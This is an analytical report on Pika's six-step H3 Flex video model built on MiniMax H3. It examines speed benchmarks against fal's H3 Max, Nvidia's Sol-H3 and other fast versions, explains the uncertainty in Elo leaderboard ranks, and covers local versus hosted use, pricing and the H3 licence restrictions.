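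Sparse attention saves more time. According to vLLM's setup instructions for H3, FastH3 makes a 15-second clip in 10.8 seconds with sparse attention, compared with 14.2 seconds with full attention. Even if all 3.4 seconds saved came from the transformer, each step would still take about 1.5 seconds.

None of these methods alone would get eight B300s down to 1.17 seconds per step. Combining them might, and so might using 16 chips without any of them. The difference matters for cost because a clip that occupies 16 chips for 7 seconds uses as much computing time as one that occupies eight chips for 14, even though the user waits half as long.

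### Why eight times fewer steps is not eight times faster

Pika says H3 Flex's six steps are about eight times fewer than its teacher's 50. The total time falls by a smaller factor because the work outside the transformer stays the same.

nyxia's *H3 LoRAs*, a page of adapters kept by a team that runs H3 in production, has figures that make the fixed part easy to estimate. On August 10, 2026, nyxia timed H3 on one H100, an older Nvidia chip, with and without LarryVrh's few-step adapter. Both clips had 124 frames, about 5 seconds, and used the same prompt, opening frame and random seed. The original model, with 49 function evaluations, took 20 minutes 40 seconds. With the adapter and six evaluations, it took 4 minutes 24 seconds.

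Each evaluation took about 7% longer with the adapter because nyxia stored the main weights as 8-bit numbers and ran the adapter separately instead of merging it into them.

Let c be the seconds per evaluation without the adapter, and F the fixed time for everything else. Then:

49c + F = 1,240

6 × 1.07c + F = 264

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 42.58c = 976, so c is about 23 seconds and F about 117.

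| | 49 evaluations | 6 evaluations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1,123 s | 147 s | 7.6 times |
| Everything else | 117 s | 117 s | none |
| Total | 1,240 s | 264 s | 4.7 times |

The fixed 117 seconds went from 9% of the total time to 44%. Even a transformer that took no time would make the original process only 10.6 times faster, because those 117 seconds would remain (Amdahl's law).

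The calculation assumes that the fixed time was the same in both runs, and it uses only one run of each kind. Using 5% or 9% instead of the rounded 7% would change the fixed time by only about 3 seconds. nyxia does not break down the 117 seconds. Moving networks in and out of the chip's memory may have taken some of that time, a delay that a server with eight larger chips can avoid.

vLLM's measurements of the original H3 lead to a similar result on much faster hardware. On eight B300s, a clip of roughly 10 seconds took 56.9 seconds from request to finished file, of which 51.8 went on 49 transformer runs. The other stages took 5.1 seconds. Six runs at the same speed would take 6.3 seconds, for a total of 11.5, which is 5.0 times faster than the original. The two estimates agree because the work outside the transformer took about 9% of the original time in both cases.

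Generation time also depends on the software, even with the same model and number of steps. On the same eight chips, the general-purpose Diffusers library took 82.2 seconds for the clip that vLLM's program made in 56.9. SGLang's developers found a larger gap on Nvidia's H200 chips, where a 5-second clip took 74.3 seconds with Diffusers and 39.7 with their own program. They did not count startup or downloading the file.

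A company can therefore make its few-step model look better by comparing it with a slow setup of the original. The hypothetical 11.5-second clip is 5.0 times faster than vLLM's 50-step result but 7.2 times faster than the Diffusers result. The extra speedup comes from the software, so users of the 50-step model could get it too.

### H3 Max and its conflicting figures

Pika compared H3 Flex with H3 Max rather than with the original H3. According to Spider's Web, Pika says H3 Flex is about 1.8 times faster on average in comparable tasks.

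fal released H3 Max in late August 2026, within a month of MiniMax publishing H3's weights. The first version of fal's announcement put it at under 3 seconds for a 5-second clip and about 35 times the throughput of MiniMax's own service. fal had trained H3 further on new data and adapted the model and the software that runs it to each other while training was still under way. It had also moved to Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system that links 72 chips. By fal's estimate, each chip was up to twice as fast as those it had used before.

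That could account for a factor of at most two out of the 35, if fal's older chips are comparable to MiniMax's. The announcement does not divide the rest between the model and the software, or give the number of steps or the number of chips per clip. fal lists lower precision, fewer steps and approximate calculations as common ways to speed up a model. It says it kept an optimization only if H3 Max held its place in the company's quality tests.

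The 35-fold figure doesn't match fal's other numbers. In a later version of the announcement, fal compares 2.78 seconds for H3 Max with 53.20 for the original H3 on the same kind of clip, a factor of 19. fal calls this "180% faster", probably with a digit missing, since the true figure is about 1,800%. Design Arena, a site where people compare AI models' output, put the factor at more than 50, according to a quotation in fal's first announcement.

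Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between waiting time and throughput, the number of clips a system completes in a given period. A server that makes four clips side by side in 8 seconds averages one every 2 seconds, but each user still waits 8 seconds. However, fal's post goes straight from "approximately 3 seconds" to 35 times the throughput, as if the two measured the same thing. If they did, the original would take 105 seconds, about twice the 53.20 seconds that fal gives elsewhere. fal may have timed MiniMax's service on different days or included its queue in only one of the figures.

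The times for 15-second clips also vary widely because the model has two versions, H3 Max and the faster H3 Max Turbo, and each runs at three resolutions. fal published these measurements on September 8.

| Clip | H3 Max | H3 Max Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, 768p | 2.46 s | 1.54 s |
| 10 seconds, 768p | 7.55 s | 4.29 s |
| 15 seconds, 480p | 3.14 s | 1.71 s |
| 15 seconds, 768p | 15.17 s | 8.44 s |
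| 15 seconds, 1080p | 17.63 s | 13.56 s |

A claim about the time needed to generate "a 15-second clip" could therefore mean anything from 1.71 to 17.63 seconds. The advertised time of under 3 seconds is for a 5-second clip, and generation time grows faster than clip length. At 768p, tripling the length makes H3 Max take six times as long, because the number of token pairs grows ninefold. H3 Max generates 5-second clips in much less time than they take to play, but 15-second clips take slightly longer to generate than to play.

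H3 Max takes only 16% longer to generate a 15-second clip at 1080p than at 768p, even though each frame has twice as many pixels. On August 31, fal's *MiniMax H3 vs. MiniMax H3 Max* (2026) listed only 480p and 768p for H3 Max. The 1080p option, which was added later, probably enlarges a smaller picture instead of denoising at full resolution.

At 7 seconds, H3 Flex is 2.2 times as fast as H3 Max (15.17 seconds) but only 1.2 times as fast as Turbo (8.44 seconds). The average speedup of 1.8 times is plausible for the standard H3 Max if H3 Flex's lead is smaller with shorter clips. But Turbo would have been a much closer rival, and it had been available for at least seven weeks when Pika released H3 Flex. Turbo also costs half as much as H3 Max, which suggests that fal reduced the computation and did not just spread it over more chips.

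It is also unclear whether Pika's and fal's times cover the same stages. fal describes its figures as denoising time, excluding queueing, prompt rewriting and encoding. It doesn't list decoding among the exclusions, so its figures may include it. If they do, and Pika compared its transformer time with them, the comparison favored H3 Flex.

fal's claim of under 3 seconds from request to finished clip is tight as well. Denoising takes 2.46 of those seconds, which leaves about half a second for the rest. The default prompt rewriting usually takes a second by itself. The claim is therefore more likely to hold with the fast rewriting mode, which fal says returns almost immediately.

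### Nvidia's versions and the cost of higher resolution

In August, Nvidia's SANA team used a different method to speed up H3. Its pipeline, described in ComfyUI Wiki's *NVIDIA H3 Super Acceleration* (2026), has H3 make a small draft of 896 by 512 pixels in four steps. A second video model, LTX, then redraws the draft at 1,344 by 768 in three more steps. The draft has 44% as many pixels as the final picture and therefore about a fifth as many token pairs, so H3 needs much less computation than it would at full size.

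On a single GB200 chip, a 5-second clip took 6.85 seconds to generate and a 10-second clip took 14.93. Both took longer to generate than to play, but the tests used one chip instead of eight. Nvidia reports that this is 22 times faster than SGLang's published result for the shorter clip and 28 times faster for the longer one, which implies that the original H3 needed about 150 seconds for the shorter clip. However, H3 supplies only the draft, and LTX adds much of the visible detail.

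The team released Sol-H3 on September 7. KOCPC's *NVIDIA and SANA Release MiniMax Sol-H3 Acceleration Solution* (2026) reports that Sol-H3 generated a 5-second clip in 1.653 seconds on eight B300s, three times as fast as playback. The system was already warmed up, used four steps and did not have to produce a video file.

Like the Sol-H3 test, vLLM's test of FastH3 used four steps on eight B300s. Excluding the time spent moving frames and building the file, FastH3 took 3.4 seconds to generate a 5-second clip, about twice as long as Sol-H3. Since both tests used the same number of steps and chips, the difference must come from the rest of the system, such as the attention method, numerical precision or decoder. The gap between Pika's time per step and FastH3's is about as large, so Pika's figure doesn't require exotic hardware.

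At higher resolutions, decoding again becomes the main delay. Open-H3-Regenerate-2K, the Nvidia and MIT tool that redraws H3's clips at 2K, came out on October 28, the day before H3 Flex. In its developers' test, reported by 东方财富网, a 5-second clip took about 15 seconds to decode with the ordinary decoder and 1.6 seconds with the fast one.

vLLM's results suggest that the 15 seconds is realistic. Decoding a 5-second clip at 768p took eight chips 0.64 seconds, or 5.1 chip-seconds. A 2K frame has about 3.6 times as many pixels, which would bring the total to 18 chip-seconds, not far from 15.

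If decoding time grows in proportion to length, the ordinary decoder would take about 45 seconds to decode a 15-second clip at 2K. That is more than six times the 7 seconds that Pika reports for the transformer. The faster decoder would take about 5 seconds. These figures exclude the extra denoising that redraws the picture, so a 2K version would take longer in total.

Pika's hosted service may avoid much of this because it enlarges finished clips, and a simple upscaler can be fast. Whatever method Pika uses, the time for a 2K or 4K export is added to the 7 seconds.

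### The timings side by side

Several other groups have timed fast versions of H3. *Video DeltaNet* reports that its eight-step model, VDN-H3, makes a 14.4-second clip in 11.23 seconds on eight B200s. The two-step pi-H3 1.5 needs about 15 seconds to make a 5-second clip on a single RTX 3090, a home graphics card from 2020, according to its developers' tests as reported by 自由時報. vLLM's instructions say that an eight-step FastH3 took 96 seconds to make a clip of about 14 seconds on eight RTX PRO 5000s, which are workstation cards.

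| System | Clip | Steps | Hardware | Time | Stages included | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 Flex | 15 s, 768p | 6 | Not given | 7 s | Transformer only | Pika |
| H3 Max | 15 s, 768p | Not given | GB200 NVL72, chips per clip not given | 15.17 s | Denoising, possibly decoding | fal |
| H3 Max Turbo | 15 s, 768p | Not given | Not given | 8.44 s | Denoising, possibly decoding | fal |
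| FastH3, full attention | 15 s, 768p | 4 | 8 B300s | 14.1 s | Request to finished file | vLLM |
| FastH3, sparse attention | 15 s, 768p | 4 | 8 B300s | 10.8 s | Server's work, including the file | vLLM |
| FastH3, eight-step | 14 s, 768p | 8 | 8 RTX PRO 5000s | 95.9 s | Generation, including the file | vLLM |
| VDN-H3 | 14.4 s | 8 | 8 B200s | 11.23 s | Not given | Its developers |
| Sol-H3 | 5 s | 4 | 8 B300s | 1.65 s | All but building the file | Nvidia |
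| Nvidia's draft and redraw | 5 s, 768p | 4 + 3 | 1 GB200 | 6.85 s | Not given | Nvidia |
| pi-H3 1.5 | 5 s | 2 | 1 RTX 3090 | About 15 s | Not given | Its developers |
| H3 with LarryVrh's adapter | 5 s | 6 | 1 H100 | 264 s | Whole run | nyxia |
| Original H3 | About 10 s, 768p | 50 | 8 B300s | 56.9 s | Request to finished file | vLLM |

Most of these groups timed their own products. nyxia is an exception, since it tested someone else's adapter. vLLM tested other developers' models, but on its own software. When vLLM published its main FastH3 results, it had not yet released the raw logs behind them.

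The two H3 Max rows are directly comparable because fal measured both in the same way on the same day. The first two FastH3 rows are roughly comparable. In a separate test with identical settings, vLLM made one measured run for each, and full attention took 14.2 seconds while sparse attention took 10.8. vLLM tested the original H3 on the same chips as FastH3 and with the same definition of a finished request, but it used different prompts and software versions and declines to calculate a speedup between them.

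The fair comparison for H3 Flex's 7 seconds is the 9.5 seconds that FastH3 spent in the transformer, not its full 14.1 seconds. On that basis, H3 Flex is 1.4 times faster while taking two more steps. However, we can infer little about the models themselves from this difference because the number of chips used for the 7-second result is unknown. The single-chip rows can't be fairly ranked with the eight-chip rows.

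Other models generated video faster than playback speed before H3 Flex. fal did so with 5-second clips in August, and by the end of that month it had a streaming version of H3 Max, which gen-ai.news' *Fal’s H3 Max Live breaks the infinite videogen barrier* (2026) also described as faster than real time. vLLM's post of September 1 reported producing complete 15-second files in about 14 seconds, and Turbo's 8.44 seconds followed a week later. Pika's 7 seconds is the shortest time in the table for a 15-second clip at 768p, while the shortest for a finished file of that length is FastH3's 10.8 seconds.

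## Quality comparisons and public leaderboards

Pika gave H3 Flex and other models the same prompts and had each make 768p clips. H3 Flex scored highest on five measures of picture and sound quality, according to a column on 东方财富网. The column omits the names of the measures and rival models, the number of prompts, and the margins. Pika published the results itself and presumably chose the prompts, rivals and measures.

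Leading on all five measures is unlikely to be luck. If four models were equally good and the measures were unrelated, a given model would have about a one in 1,000 chance of leading on all five. But quality measures often rise and fall together, which makes a chance lead on all five more likely, and a consistent lead can still be too small to see.

The measures may also rate H3 Flex higher than viewers would. Pika trained the model to make sharper and more attractive clips, so it would do well on any automatic score that resembled the rewards used in training. Wang and colleagues' four-step student model beat the original H3 on an automatic score but clearly lost to it when people compared the clips.

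Using an AI model to judge the clips would raise a similar problem. *GenAI Arena* (2024) compared AI judges with human votes on generated images and video. The best judge, GPT-4o, reached a correlation of only 0.22 on quality and did no better than random guessing on the other criteria. Today's models are much more capable, but a developer who uses one as a judge still needs to check its judgments against human ones.

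Pika's showcase clips are weaker evidence than its test. According to gen-ai.news, the model card states that the clips are not benchmarks of throughput, or speed, and that the released files may not reproduce them exactly. Pika's hosted service includes prompt enhancement, which could explain some of the difference. Companies also pick showcase clips because they look good, so the clips don't show how often a model produces results of that quality.

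### Which board ranked H3 Flex eighth

Pika said H3 Flex entered Design Arena's text-to-video board as the top open-weight model. 东方财富网 reports that it ranked eighth on an "Arena" text-to-video board and first among the open models. The name is ambiguous because Magic Hour's *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026) draws on three separate boards with "Arena" in their names: Design Arena, Arena, and the Video Arena of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

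Artificial Analysis is the easiest leaderboard to rule out as the source of the eighth-place ranking. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reported on November 13 that at least one open-weight model was in the top three by Artificial Analysis votes, so the best open model is very unlikely to have been eighth there two weeks earlier.

The evidence for ruling out Arena is weaker. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, lists Alibaba's Wan 3.0 as eighth on the video board for November 9–15, but H3 Flex could have been eighth at the start of the month and then moved. Still, both accounts of H3 Flex call it the top open model on a text-to-video board, so they most likely refer to the same board, Design Arena.

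The startup Arcada Labs describes its Design Arena as a crowdsourced benchmark on which ordinary users judge AI-made websites, images, audio and video.

东方财富网 doesn't say whether the original MiniMax H3 was also on the board. If it was, H3 Flex must have ranked above it, since H3 is also an open-weight model. That would be the closest thing to a public comparison between the six-step model and its 50-step starting point. 东方财富网 also gives no score or vote count for H3 Flex, and the model's current rank is unclear.

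### From votes to ratings

On these boards, a viewer sees two clips made from the same prompt or the same starting image, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one. The site turns many such choices into a rating for each model, usually on the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, the predicted share of votes for it is:

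share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D / 400))

With a 50-point lead, the higher-rated model should win about 57% of comparisons, since 10^(−50/400) is 0.75 and 1 / 1.75 is 0.571. The expected win rate is 51.4% for a 10-point lead, 64% for 100 points and 76% for 200 points.

In chess, ratings change after every game:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − predicted share)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings change. With K at 32, the model with the 50-point lead would gain 13.7 points by winning and lose 18.3 by losing, because a loss is less expected.

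This makes a rating depend on the order of the votes, which is reasonable for a chess player who improves but not for a model that stays the same. A board can instead use all the votes at once to find the ratings that make them most probable. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes this approach for one of Arena's other boards, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Reward models use the same formula on a different scale, where one unit equals about 174 Elo points.

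Fitting also lets a board rank two models that nobody has compared directly. Suppose model A beats B in 57 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 64 of 100. The fitted leads are about 50 and 100 points, so A leads C by about 150 and should win 70% of comparisons between them. This works only if one number captures how good a model is. If C makes unusually good dialogue and A doesn't, A might win less often than predicted.

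Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged. H3 has about 1,356 points on one Artificial Analysis board and had 1,184 on another, but that doesn't mean it does better on the first.

### How many votes a place needs

In August 2026, MiniMax H3 was second for clips made from a starting image, with 1,184 points from 6,483 samples, according to Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. The site gives a 95% confidence interval of 9 points either way. A simple calculation comes close to this. For an evenly matched model with n votes, the margin of error on its share of the votes is about

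0.98 / √n

With 6,483 votes, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is 1.2 percentage points. Near an even split, one percentage point equals about 7 Elo points, so the margin on the rating is about 8.5 Elo points.

Google's Gemini Omni Flash scored 1,182 on the same board, with a margin of 8. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(9² + 8²), or about 12 points, so the two-point gap could easily be chance. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to video models, looked at three Artificial Analysis boards on August 6 and found Gemini ahead by 5 points for text-to-video and by 2 for image-to-video, with H3 ahead by 9 for editing. It concluded that the two models were tied, because all three gaps were no larger than the margins on the individual scores.

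Margins of error shrink slowly as votes come in. In March, the model in first place on Arena (2026) had 5,537 votes and a margin of error of 16 points, so its true rank could have been anywhere from first to sixth. The model in sixth place had six times as many votes and a margin of error of 9 points.

Eighth place is especially uncertain when nearby scores are close. On Arena's text-to-video board of May 12, the eighth model had 108,058 votes and a margin of error of only 7 points, but it could have ranked anywhere from third to eleventh. Only 15 points separated it from third place. The leader scored 100 points higher, but viewers would still have preferred the eighth model's clip in 36% of comparisons between the two.

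H3 Flex probably had far fewer votes. 东方财富网 reported the model's rank on November 1, three days after the release, so it had little time to collect votes unless Pika had submitted it earlier. With 200 votes, the margin of error would be about 48 points. On Arena's May board, a model with the eighth-place score and that margin could have belonged anywhere from third to below twelfth.

More votes reduce random error but don't make the voters or prompts more representative. Artificial Analysis counts only its own vetted evaluators' votes on clips with sound, while Design Arena relies on votes from its users. The two groups may want different things from a video, so a model could rank higher on one leaderboard than the other even with millions of votes on each.

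### What the ratings leave out

Sound can change a rating, so Artificial Analysis keeps separate boards for clips with and without it. Its *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* lists MiniMax H3 at 1,356 on the silent image-to-video board, 12 points behind Gemini Omni Flash. On the August board with sound, H3 was two points ahead. The difference between the boards is too small to attribute to H3's sound, and the silent ratings also include public votes from before 2026. Separate boards still matter for H3 Flex, because a silent rating would not reflect good synchronization or broken speech.

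Leaderboard results also depend on prompts, because MiniMax's and Pika's hosted services can both rewrite them. If a leaderboard sends a one-line prompt to such a service, its voters judge the rewriting along with the video model. Someone who downloads H3 Flex and types the same line may get a worse clip. A text-to-video leaderboard also doesn't test references, which Pika presents as one of the model's main features.

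Developers can't tell from a leaderboard's overall rating why a model lost. Sacra's *Design Arena From Ranking to Diagnostics*, an investment research note, lists what a more useful service would add, including the types of prompt a model fails on and the groups of users who disagree.

Artificial Analysis bases its Elo scores on viewers' choices between two videos, not on speed or price. H3 Flex's main advantage, finishing in six steps, would therefore not raise its score. The site lists prices in a separate column of its leaderboards. In August, a minute of video cost $7.80 from MiniMax H3, $9.07 from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and $6.00 from Gemini Omni Flash.

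A faster, lower-quality model can still give its users better results, because they can make several clips and keep the best. A 50-point leaderboard lead corresponds to odds of 4 to 3 in a one-to-one comparison. If a user makes one clip with the stronger model and two with the weaker one, and the same odds extend to a choice among three clips, the clips' chances of being the best are in the ratio 4 to 3 to 3. The best clip then comes from the weaker model 60% of the time. This works only if the weaker model's two clips differ enough from each other, and distillation tends to reduce that variety.

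A faster version of a model can do almost as well with voters as the standard one. In an undated snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, Google's Veo 3.1 had 1,094 points and Veo 3.1 Fast had 1,089, each ±9. The fast version cost $9 a minute and the standard one cost $24.

Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super, which has open weights, is another example. On the silent image-to-video board, its four-step version had 1,275 points and its standard version had 1,253. A 22-point lead predicts only a 53% share of the votes, and the versions may differ in more than their number of steps. Still, if using four steps had seriously reduced quality, the faster version should have scored much lower than the standard one.

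### Where the rivals stand

fal's H3 Max was first on the image-to-video boards of both Design Arena and Artificial Analysis by September 1, according to 张 (2026), in *两天涨超20%，MiniMax要支棱起来了？*, an article about MiniMax's share price. This is the best public evidence that a much faster H3 can still please viewers. But fal had also trained the model on new data, which could have made up for quality lost in the speedup.

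| Model | Board | Date (2026) | Place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 Flex | Probably Design Arena, text-to-video | By November 1 | 8 | Not given |
| H3 Max | Design Arena, image-to-video | By September 1 | 1 | Not given |
| H3 Max | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video | By September 1 | 1 | Not given |
| Seedance 2.0 | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound | August | 1 | 1,191 ± 7 |
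| MiniMax H3 | Same | August | 2 | 1,184 ± 9 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Same | August | 3 | 1,182 ± 8 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Same, later snapshot | Probably autumn | 4 | 1,132 |
| Wan 3.0 | Same, later snapshot | Probably autumn | 5 | 1,127 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Arena, video | November 9–15 | 6 | Not given |
| Seedance 2.5 | Arena, video | November 9–15 | 7 | Not given |
| Wan 3.0 | Arena, video | November 9–15 | 8 | Not given |

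These rows come from different boards and dates, so they don't form a single ranking. H3 Max's first places were for clips made from an image, while H3 Flex's eighth place was for clips made from text.

Rankings can also change quickly. Wan 3.0 entered Arena's video board in the top three in the week ending September 6, as IT之家 reported at the time, and was eighth ten weeks later. A model can fall without getting worse, because new rivals can rank above it. On November 5, for example, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on two Arena boards, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. Newer versions don't always rank higher than older ones. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 was one place below Seedance 2.0 in mid-November. IT之家 warns readers to treat models as tied when the gap between them is within the margin of error.

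### Independent tests

No independent test comparing H3 Flex with the original H3 at 50 steps seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Spider's Web repeated Pika's claim that the picture quality is good enough for professional projects, but didn't report a test of its own.

DoNews tested four other models, Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0, to see which most reliably produced a usable clip, taking into account failed attempts, waiting time and faithfulness to the prompt and reference material. One prompt called for a kung fu fight in an office, timed in seconds, with an old woman knocking away a flying stack of folders while the handbag on her arm stayed still. A prompt like this quickly exposes weak physics and missed instructions. The article also lists complaints from professional video makers, such as Chinese shop signs turning into gibberish or a character's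 face changing between shots. Voters who see one short clip from each model would rarely notice the face changes.

Informal tests of other few-step adapters can reveal problems that a leaderboard would not show. One user heard faulty Persian and Kurdish speech from a four-step version of H3 and traced most of the problem to the adapter's changes to the feed-forward layers, according to Hugging Face's *minimax h3 fl2va fp8 4steps*. Reducing those changes to 83% strength and the attention changes to 34% fixed the Persian and Kurdish speech but made the English worse. Nobody appears to have published even an informal check like this for H3 Flex.

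Both models can be downloaded, so a proper test would not be hard to set up. A tester could give H3 and H3 Flex the same detailed scripts and starting noise, use the same decoder, and ask people to compare the clips without knowing which model made each one. About 400 votes, not counting ties, would usually be enough to detect a 57% preference. At the speed vLLM measured on eight B300 chips, making 400 ten-second clips with the original H3 would take a little over six hours.

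## How H3 Flex and similar models are used

People can use H3 Flex by downloading Pika's adapters and running them with MiniMax H3 on their own computers, or by paying Pika to generate clips on its servers.

| | On the user's computer | On Pika's service |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 480p or 768p | Also 1080p, 2K and 4K |
| Sound | One mixed stereo track | Also five separate tracks |
| Prompt | The user writes the full script | The service can expand a short prompt |
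| Cost | Hardware, electricity and possibly a licence | From $0.01 per second of video |

Video made from text or an image starts at $0.01 per second, and video made from references starts at $0.03. The Rundown AI's *Pika previews Enact for directing AI video in real time* (2026) attributes these prices to Pika's technical report. At these rates, a 15-second clip costs at least 15 cents, or 45 cents with references, which take longer to process. These are starting rates, so higher resolutions probably cost more.

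### Running H3 Flex locally

According to Atlas Cloud, a home user needs 42.5 GB of H3 files, compared with 123.6 GB for the larger download. Leaving out the 13 billion AdaLN parameters saves about 26 GB at 16 bits each, so most of the reduction must come from storing the remaining parameters in fewer bits. Each of Pika's two adapters adds just under 3 GB.

*FastH3 Live*, a package for running the four-step FastH3 on one Nvidia RTX 5090, gives more detail on the memory needed. In 8-bit form, the transformer takes about 20 GB and the prompt encoder about 26 GB, so they don't fit together in the card's 32 GB. The computer holds them in its 64 GB of main memory and moves each onto the card when needed. When main memory ran short, some clips took 15 seconds and others 20 to 38.

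On this card, generating a 15-second clip at 448 by 448 pixels took 19.2 seconds, including 12.7 for the four denoising steps. At the same pace, six steps would take 19.1 seconds and bring the total to 25.5. H3 Flex would therefore take much longer to generate such a clip than the clip takes to play, even on one of the fastest home graphics cards and with a fifth as many pixels per frame as 768p video.

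Some users may accept the wait to keep their material private. MiniMax's terms for its own hosted service let the company use customers' inputs and clips to improve its products, according to Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License*. An advertising agency working on an unannounced product might not want to agree to that.

### Separate sound tracks and 4K

The five separate tracks let an editor replace the music in a clip without changing the dialogue, or translate the dialogue and keep the footsteps. With H3's single stereo track, someone working at home would first have to use a program to separate the sounds.

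Separating a finished mix is difficult because many sets of tracks add up to the same sound. If the program leaves a little of the music in the dialogue track, nobody will notice while both tracks are playing, but the leftover music becomes audible once the editor mutes the music track. Tracks split out of a finished mix are therefore better for small volume changes than for removing a sound altogether.

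The 4K picture isn't native either, as Spider's Web warned its readers. A 4K frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels has eight times as many pixels as a 768p one, so the upscaler estimates seven out of every eight. The result can look much sharper on a large screen, but upscaling won't correct mistakes such as a hand with six fingers.

### Many drafts, one finished clip

The two resolutions suit a user who makes many cheap drafts and pays to finish only one. Spider's Web expects H3 Flex's speed to matter when people revise the same material repeatedly.

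In the earlier timings on eight B300 chips, the original H3 took 56.9 seconds to generate a 10-second clip. With six steps at the same speed per step, the same clip would take about 11.5 seconds.

| | 50 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 57 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| 20 drafts | 19 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 20 drafts, watching each before starting the next | 22 minutes | 7 minutes |

A user saves 45 seconds on one clip and 15 minutes on 20. Few people would accept a worse picture to save 45 seconds, but saving 15 minutes may let a user try a fifth camera angle instead of settling for the fourth.

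The time the user spends between drafts limits the benefit of a faster model. If the user takes another minute to judge each draft and rewrite the prompt, the totals become 42 and 27 minutes, and the fast model is only 1.6 times as productive. Making it even faster would hardly help. A user who requests all 20 drafts at once avoids most of this delay, but can't use the first draft to improve the prompt for the second.

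Twenty 10-second drafts on H3 Flex cost $2 at Pika's starting rate. They would have cost $28 on the original H3 at the $0.14 per second Atlas Cloud charged in August, although that price included 2K output.

The most relevant cost is that of a usable clip. If only one H3 Flex draft in 20 is good enough, a usable clip costs $2. The original H3, at $1.40 a clip, would match that if 70% of its clips were usable. H3 Flex could save money even with a far lower success rate than H3's, provided the user doesn't mind sorting through the failures. The Rundown AI also notes that any saving depends on the number of attempts and the amount of editing afterward.

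The success rate probably varies by task. The Rundown AI reports that in Pika's own preference study, people favored competing models on physics, some action scenes and stories that span several scenes, even though Pika released H3 Flex partly for multi-shot stories. A company has little reason to publish unfavorable results about its own model unless they are true.

The finishing stage has to start from the chosen draft, because running the same prompt again at a higher resolution would start from a different grid of noise and give a different clip. The 50-step H3 can also produce a different clip, even from the same noise. Pika's service enlarges the draft, and local users can do the same or redraw it with a tool such as Open-H3-Regenerate-2K.

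### What the licence allows

The MiniMax H3 Community License covers the downloadable weights. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to H3 and so benefits when people choose hosted models, has reviewed the licence clause by clause. The licence excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States, and also forbids using or displaying the model's output there. Atlas Cloud gives the example of an advertiser who lawfully makes a commercial in Singapore but breaks the licence by showing it in Berlin.

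Elsewhere, people can download and modify H3 and use it commercially, with these main conditions:

- A company whose products and services bring in more than $20 million a year needs MiniMax's written authorization.
- A commercial product that uses the model must show the name "MiniMax H3" in its interface.
- A company that offers the model to others must build safeguards against abuse, provide a way to report it and suspend repeat offenders.
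- Nobody may use H3 or its output to improve a different AI model.
- Users are responsible for what they generate and must defend MiniMax against claims that arise from it.

These terms apply to H3 Flex because anyone who runs it has to load H3's weights, and Pika can't waive MiniMax's conditions on them. The adapters themselves are probably also subject to the licence. *FastH3 Live*'s developer treats a converted copy of FastH3 as a "Model Derivative" under the same agreement, and requires people to confirm that they are outside the excluded places before downloading it.

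Pika is an American company, so under these terms it would need MiniMax's permission to work with the weights. That permission would not automatically cover other Americans who download the adapters.

Developers in excluded places such as Paris can download H3 Flex as easily as those in Tokyo, but they have no right to run it without a separate licence. One commenter on MiniMax's model page predicted that only companies would comply, since nothing stops an individual from downloading the weights. The restriction still has some effect on individual developers. Vflash, a project for running H3 faster, has published its code but is withholding its converted weights and adapters until it has authorization, because posting them on a public page would also distribute them in the excluded territories.

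MiniMax's *Q&A About License* says the exclusions exist because rules on AI video are changing quickly in those places and because Hollywood studios are suing the company in the United States. The hosted service is available worldwide because MiniMax can filter requests on its own servers, but it can't control what people do with a downloaded copy. MiniMax describes the restriction as temporary. In November, though, it released an image model, H3-Image, with the same four exclusions, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026).

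Organizations in the excluded places can apply for a licence. MiniMax says it reviews their intended use and safeguards, but one of its staff told a commenter that applicants would get access automatically. If so, the review can't be very thorough. Another commenter pointed out that the form requires a company name, which leaves hobbyists unsure how to apply.

None of this applies to customers of a hosted service, who never receive the weights. Their rights depend on the provider's terms. A filmmaker in Chicago who wants H3 Flex for paid work would therefore find using Pika's service simpler than running the "open" version at home.

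### Paying for local use

Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI, sells commercial licences for running H3 locally. According to Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), these licences are available worldwide. The Professional tier has a fixed monthly price and covers up to 10 users. The Enterprise tier is an annual agreement for companies that build MiniMax's models into their products. Comfy doesn't publish either price. Neither tier allows the buyer to resell access to the model.

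Comfy tells everyone who runs H3 locally for business to buy a licence. Atlas Cloud interprets the Community License to mean that a small company in Canada, for example, doesn't need to buy one. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, so a business should check the agreement itself.

Comfy's licence also covers training adapters for a particular character, product or style. A studio may value this more than generation speed, because a hosted service might not offer it.

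### Live video

A model that generates video faster than it plays can, in principle, keep a stream going indefinitely. Viewers' comments steer Infinite Slop, a live stream made with fal's H3 Max. *FastH3 Live* runs a similar stream on a home computer, generating the next clip while the current one plays. It picks scenes at random from a file of 321 and fills the roles from a list of hundreds of recognizable characters. The program rereads the file before every clip, so a streamer can add viewers' suggestions while it runs.

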